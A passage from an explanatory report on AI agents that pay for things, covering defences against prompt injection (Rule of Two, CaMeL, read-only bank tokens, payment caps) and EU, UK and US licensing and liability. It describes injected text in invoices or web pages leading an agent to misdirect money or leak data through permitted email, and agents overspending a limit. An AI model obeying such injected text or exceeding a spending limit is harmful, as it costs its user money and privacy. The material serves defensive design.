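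For Ruth's invoice, the reading agent should therefore pass on an amount and an account number, and no free text. Either value could still be wrong. The two-agent design limits the kinds of mistake that reading can cause, but something else has to check the values.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, lets suppliers label their tools as read-only. An agent's software may then use those tools without asking the user for permission. But the label is only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A dishonest supplier can put it on a tool that deletes files, and nothing in the standard stops the tool from deleting them.

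An accurate label can also mislead. "Read-only" means that a tool doesn't modify its environment. A tool that fetches web pages fits that definition, even though fetching a page can send data out. The standard has a separate label for tools that deal with the outside world, but no label on a single tool can show whether it is dangerous in combination with another. For example, a tool that searches Ruth's email may be harmless alone but dangerous alongside one that opens web pages. The maintainers recommend network controls or isolation for anyone who needs a guarantee.

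The "accounts" label on an open banking token is different because the bank enforces it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) looks at combinations. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

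An agent that reads Ruth's bank transactions has the first two properties, because the transactions are private and strangers wrote some of the text. Under Meta's rule, that agent shouldn't pay anyone without supervision, and it shouldn't freely open web pages either. Unlike PSD2's split, the rule puts sending data in the same class as sending money, which is a better division for AI agents.

The rule still allows useful designs. The travel assistant in Meta's example asks the user to confirm each booking and visits only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. It could compare washing machines online while it has no information about Ruth's finances, then be disconnected from the internet before it reads her balance.

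Meta acknowledges that users may approve things blindly and that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. The rule is also poorly suited to agents that work in the background, such as one that shops under a standing mandate while Ruth is asleep.

The rule is only as strong as the way a developer applies it. Software that removes a tool from the agent still works when an injection succeeds, but a sentence asking the model not to use that tool may not. The same question separates the other controls:

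| Control | What enforces it | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only bank token | The bank | Reveal what it has read |
| Cap on total payments | The bank | Misdirect money up to the cap |
| Approval of each payment | The bank, with Ruth | Request a payment that she wrongly approves |
| Limits on web and email access | The network or isolated computer | Send data through any channel that remains open |
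| Plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | Ordinary software around the model | Fill in false values, unless data rules prevent it |
| Read-only label on a tool | Nothing by itself | Whatever the tool can really do |
| Training against prompt injection | The model's own behaviour | Anything its tokens and tools allow |

The row on web and email access needs care because an agent can send the wrong data through a channel it is permitted to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a prompt injection that could make an agent with permission to send email include sensitive data in a plausible message.

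### Which parts of the split survive

A read-only token still limits direct loss. If an injection takes over an agent that holds only a reading token from the UK's API, the bank will refuse to make a payment with it, however clever the injection was. The token protects less in the United States, where the agent might read an account number that is enough to take money. If the agent also holds a paying token with a total budget of £200, the most it can lose is £200. Better training makes successful attacks rarer, but a cap limits the damage even from an attack nobody has anticipated. Kurakin and colleagues, who work for a company that trains these models, also conclude that defences shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

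Narrowing read permissions and deleting the data after each task both help, because a prompt injection can leak only what the agent can still access.

Viewing is not a safely separate activity when the agent can also act. Separate tokens do little if the same model reads a stranger's text and then decides how to use the payment token. Checking Ruth's identity every 180 days doesn't help much either, because a prompt injection can do damage within seconds of the agent reading it.

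In a careful design, one model reads the plumber's invoice, with no access to the web or to Ruth's other data, and returns an amount and an account number. Ordinary software compares that number with the account she paid last time she used the plumber. If it matches and the £180 is within her limit, the payment goes through. If the number is new, her bank asks her to approve the payment on its own screen, and she phones the plumber before approving it.

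## Who needs a licence, and who pays, when an AI agent moves money?

Even a well-designed agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Who bears the loss depends partly on which company is legally providing the payment service, and that can be hard to tell. For example, Ruth might use one company's assistant, which runs on a second company's model and reaches her bank through a third company's connection.

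EU and UK payment law has no separate category for AI agents. A developer needs approval for the same activities as any other company, so whether it needs approval depends on how the whole product works, as the consultancy Buckingham Capital Consulting points out.

### A chatbot that shows account data

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how much she spent on trains last year, and it answers using data from her accounts at two banks. If the chatbot's developer connects to the banks and fetches the data, the developer is providing an account information service and must register. The same rule applies whether a language model or a bar chart presents the figures.

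Many developers will rely on a licensed partner that has connections to banks, but they may still need to register themselves. In the UK, the company that needs approval is generally the one that gives the customer the combined information she asked it for, which may be the developer. The developer can solve this by becoming the partner's registered representative, which makes the partner responsible for what the developer does. The law calls this representative an "agent", a term unrelated to AI agents. If Ruth's bank runs the chatbot, its banking licence already covers the service. If she uploads a statement herself, the developer has no access to her account and probably doesn't need to register, though data protection law still applies.

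A chatbot can also end up doing other regulated work. If Ruth asks where she could borrow €2,000 and it introduces her to a lender, that may count as credit broking. The chatbot may do this simply because she asked, whereas a conventional budgeting app can do it only if its developer has written the code.

### An agent that prepares a payment for approval

Suppose an agent finds Ruth a €160 train ticket and prepares the payment, which she approves at her bank. If the developer's software sends the order to her bank, the developer is acting as a PISP and needs a licence. Her approval doesn't remove that requirement, because customers also approve payments at their bank in ordinary payment initiation.

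The developer can avoid this if the agent only writes out the amount and account number and Ruth enters them in her bank's app, because she then starts the payment herself. The agent could also type her card number into the railway's checkout. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system that only stores payment details or passes them to shops may not need authorisation, while one that starts payments or holds customers' money in a wallet may need it.

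This creates an incentive to use the payment method that gives Ruth less control. An agent that types in a card number may need no licence, but an agent that sends the same €160 through a bank's API needs one. Anyone who reads a reusable card number can try to pay with it, much as they could with an American account number.

### An agent that pays while the customer is away

The same activities need approval when an agent pays under a standing mandate, but it is harder to say which company performs them. Suppose a licensed PISP sends the orders, while the developer's agent decides when, whom and how much to pay. If the PISP forwards every request without checking it, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the developer is initiating the payments. The PISP has a much stronger case that it is the initiator if it has its own contract with Ruth, applies the limits in her mandate and handles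 her complaints. In the EU, the authentication rules would still allow few such payments.

A developer might instead look to EU law's exemption for some payments made through a commercial agent, a business authorised to negotiate or conclude a sale for the buyer or the seller. The Fine Print (2026), a legal blog, notes that the PSR's version appears narrower, because the agreement must give the commercial agent "a real scope to negotiate" or to conclude the deal. A developer could argue that software free to choose among trains has that scope. If this argument worked, giving an agent more freedom would perversely make its developer less likely to need a licence.

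| What the developer's product does | Who probably needs approval in the EU and UK |
|---|---|
| Fetches account data from banks and shows it | The developer, as an AISP |
| Shows data that a licensed partner fetches | The partner, and possibly the developer |
| Writes out payment details for Ruth to enter at her bank | Nobody new |
| Types Ruth's card number into a shop's checkout | Possibly nobody new |
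| Sends payment orders to Ruth's bank | The developer, as a PISP |
| Tells a licensed PISP what to pay | The PISP, and possibly the developer |
| Holds Ruth's money and pays from it | The developer, as a payment or e-money institution |

### The FCA's guidance of November 2026

The FCA wrote its November guidance for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It says bluntly that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later as they develop. The FCA therefore plans to keep assessing these products as they change. It also acknowledges that the legal questions can be harder when a language model draws on personal context.

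Financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible for AI systems the firms buy from someone else. Firms should also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. According to Albu, they need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

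If Ruth has approved a payment order and it reaches her UK bank through an authorised payment initiation service provider (PISP), the bank generally has to treat it like an order she placed herself. The bank has more freedom to refuse an agent that logs in with her password.

The guidance was part of a joint effort by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators. In October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The four regulators then wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies launching these products, in a letter the DRCF (2026) published on 16 November. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early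 or open".

The regulators had earlier considered their rulebooks broad enough for AI, Linklaters reported. But in March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether agentic payments require new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). It is also planning an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but hasn't set a date. The November guidance covers when developers may need a licence, but it doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistake.

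### A ticket for the wrong day

Suppose Ruth tells an agent to spend up to €200 on a train from Paris to Lyon on Friday. The agent buys a €160 ticket for Saturday, which the railway won't exchange or refund.

Under PSD2, a payment is authorised if Ruth consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she approved €160 to the railway on her bank's screen, she clearly consented. If her bank held a mandate for up to €200 to the railway, she probably did too, because the mandate covered the amount and the payee. She told the agent about Friday but didn't make it a condition of the payment. The bank therefore owes her nothing, and PSD2's refund chain doesn't start. The result is the same under UK law.

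Ruth has no good claim against the railway either, because it supplied the ticket the agent ordered. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover train tickets in the EU or the UK.

That leaves the developer. In the UK, a company that sells a service to a consumer must provide it with reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't exclude that duty. EU law requires a digital service to match its contract and to work as well as customers can reasonably expect. Ruth could use either rule to argue that an agent told to buy a Friday ticket shouldn't buy one for Saturday. The developer might reply that her instruction was ambiguous, or that an occasional mistake doesn't show a lack of care. No rule makes it pay by the next business day, and few people would go to court over €160. (The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but it compensates for injuries, damaged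 property and lost data, not for a useless ticket.)

If the developer compensates Ruth, it can try to recover the money from the model's supplier, but their contract may rule that out.

### When the agent exceeds its limit

The result can change if the agent spends €240 when Ruth's mandate at her bank has a €200 limit. She didn't consent to that payment, so the bank has to refund her, and it can recover the money from a PISP that caused the error. But if the €200 limit appeared only in her message to the agent, and she approved €240 on her bank's screen without noticing the amount, she authorised the payment and would again have to pursue the developer.

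A limit held by the bank therefore blocks payments that exceed it and makes the bank responsible for enforcing it. The bank has no such responsibility for a limit typed into a chat window.

The hardest case is an agent that logs in with Ruth's password and pays €240 without asking her. In the EU and UK, her bank might argue that she authorised the payment by giving the agent access, and courts don't appear to have decided whether an agent's use of a customer's login counts as the customer's consent. The bank might also argue that sharing the password was gross negligence, but that argument fails if the bank skipped strong customer authentication.

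American law protects the customer less. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave her login details to the person who made it. The official commentary applies this even when that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank would argue that the same reasoning covers the company behind an AI agent.

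| What happened | Who bears the loss in the EU and UK | Who bears it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong ticket within its limit | Ruth, unless the developer pays | Ruth, unless the developer pays |
| The bank paid €240 despite holding a €200 limit | The bank, which may recover from a PISP | Probably the bank |
| Ruth approved €240 at her bank without noticing | Ruth, unless the developer pays | Ruth, unless the developer pays |
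| The agent used her password to pay €240 without asking | Unsettled | Probably Ruth |

Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password can shift liability to the customer. Banks have begun to tell customers something similar. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi added a caution to its online user agreement in November. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports warnings from all three banks. Such terms can't override Regulation E, so the warnings mainly show how the banks interpret the regulation.

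That reading is weaker if a prompt injection takes over the agent. Ruth gave her password to the agent's developer, but a thief she has never dealt with caused the payment. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A dispute like Ruth's looks like a good candidate for an early case.

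### Why American banks are keeping agents out

In October 2026, several large American banks decided not to wait for the courts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that within a week they adopted the same policy, under which outside agents may see accounts but may not move money on their own. No law requires this split between viewing and paying. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Citi, for example, doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions on its platforms, but customers can still give certain open banking providers read-only access.

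Bank of America says it will keep its restriction while it develops protocols for deciding who is ultimately liable for payments an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Its concern is reasonable, because an American bank must investigate when Ruth disputes a payment, but it can't see what she told her agent. A signed record of her instructions would help the bank decide whether the agent had exceeded them.

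The banks also have money at stake. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more. If an agent moved $10,000 of Ruth's savings to an account paying 3 percentage points more, she would gain $300 a year and her bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Banning agents from moving money prevents this as well as fraud. Still, Beliūnas reports that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to get access, which suggests that they object more to shared passwords than to agents themselves.

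An advantage of having a licence is that European banks couldn't impose the same ban on an agent that pays through a licensed PISP. The law decides which companies get access, rather than a bank with deposits to protect.

### New rules or the existing ones?

In its *AI Adoption Plan*, the payments company GoCardless argues that agentic payments should build on providers that regulators already supervise, with identity, consent and revocation designed in from the start. GoCardless is one of these providers and would gain from this, but the argument has merit. The current rules already cover companies that send payment orders, and such a company can do the same damage whether a person or a model chose the payee.

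The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and on dividing liability between the customer, the developer, the payment company and the shop. One existing model is the UK rule that splits scam refunds equally between the sending and receiving payment companies. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment companies to large losses overall, because agents can approve many payments quickly. It suggests that payment companies agree with developers in advance how to share losses.

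The worry about scale is justified. If a faulty update made an agent buy 50,000 useless tickets at €160 each, customers would lose €8 million. A new PISP may have only €200,000 in capital and insurance cover combined, and its insurance is meant to cover payments that go wrong, not correctly executed payments for the wrong thing. Making every agent developer become a PISP would therefore do little to help Ruth with her Saturday ticket.

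No one seems to have made a detailed proposal yet for a licence for agent developers. The best argument for one is that the existing roles depend on who can view an account, start a payment or hold money. An agent's developer may do none of these and still control what Ruth buys. A new licence could require insurance against bad purchases and a quick way to complain. But it would make a payments regulator responsible for how well software chooses trains and washing machines, which has little to do with payments.

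A narrower reform would extend PSD2's burden of proof on PISPs to agent developers. A developer would have to prove that its agent followed the customer's instructions, or refund her. It would have to record what she asked for and what the agent bought, and give her a copy of her instructions when she sets the task so that nobody can alter them later. If the record shows that Ruth asked for a Friday ticket and the agent bought one for Saturday, she would get her €160 back without having to explain how a language model works. The rule would help her less if her instructions were vague, such as "buy a good washing machine".
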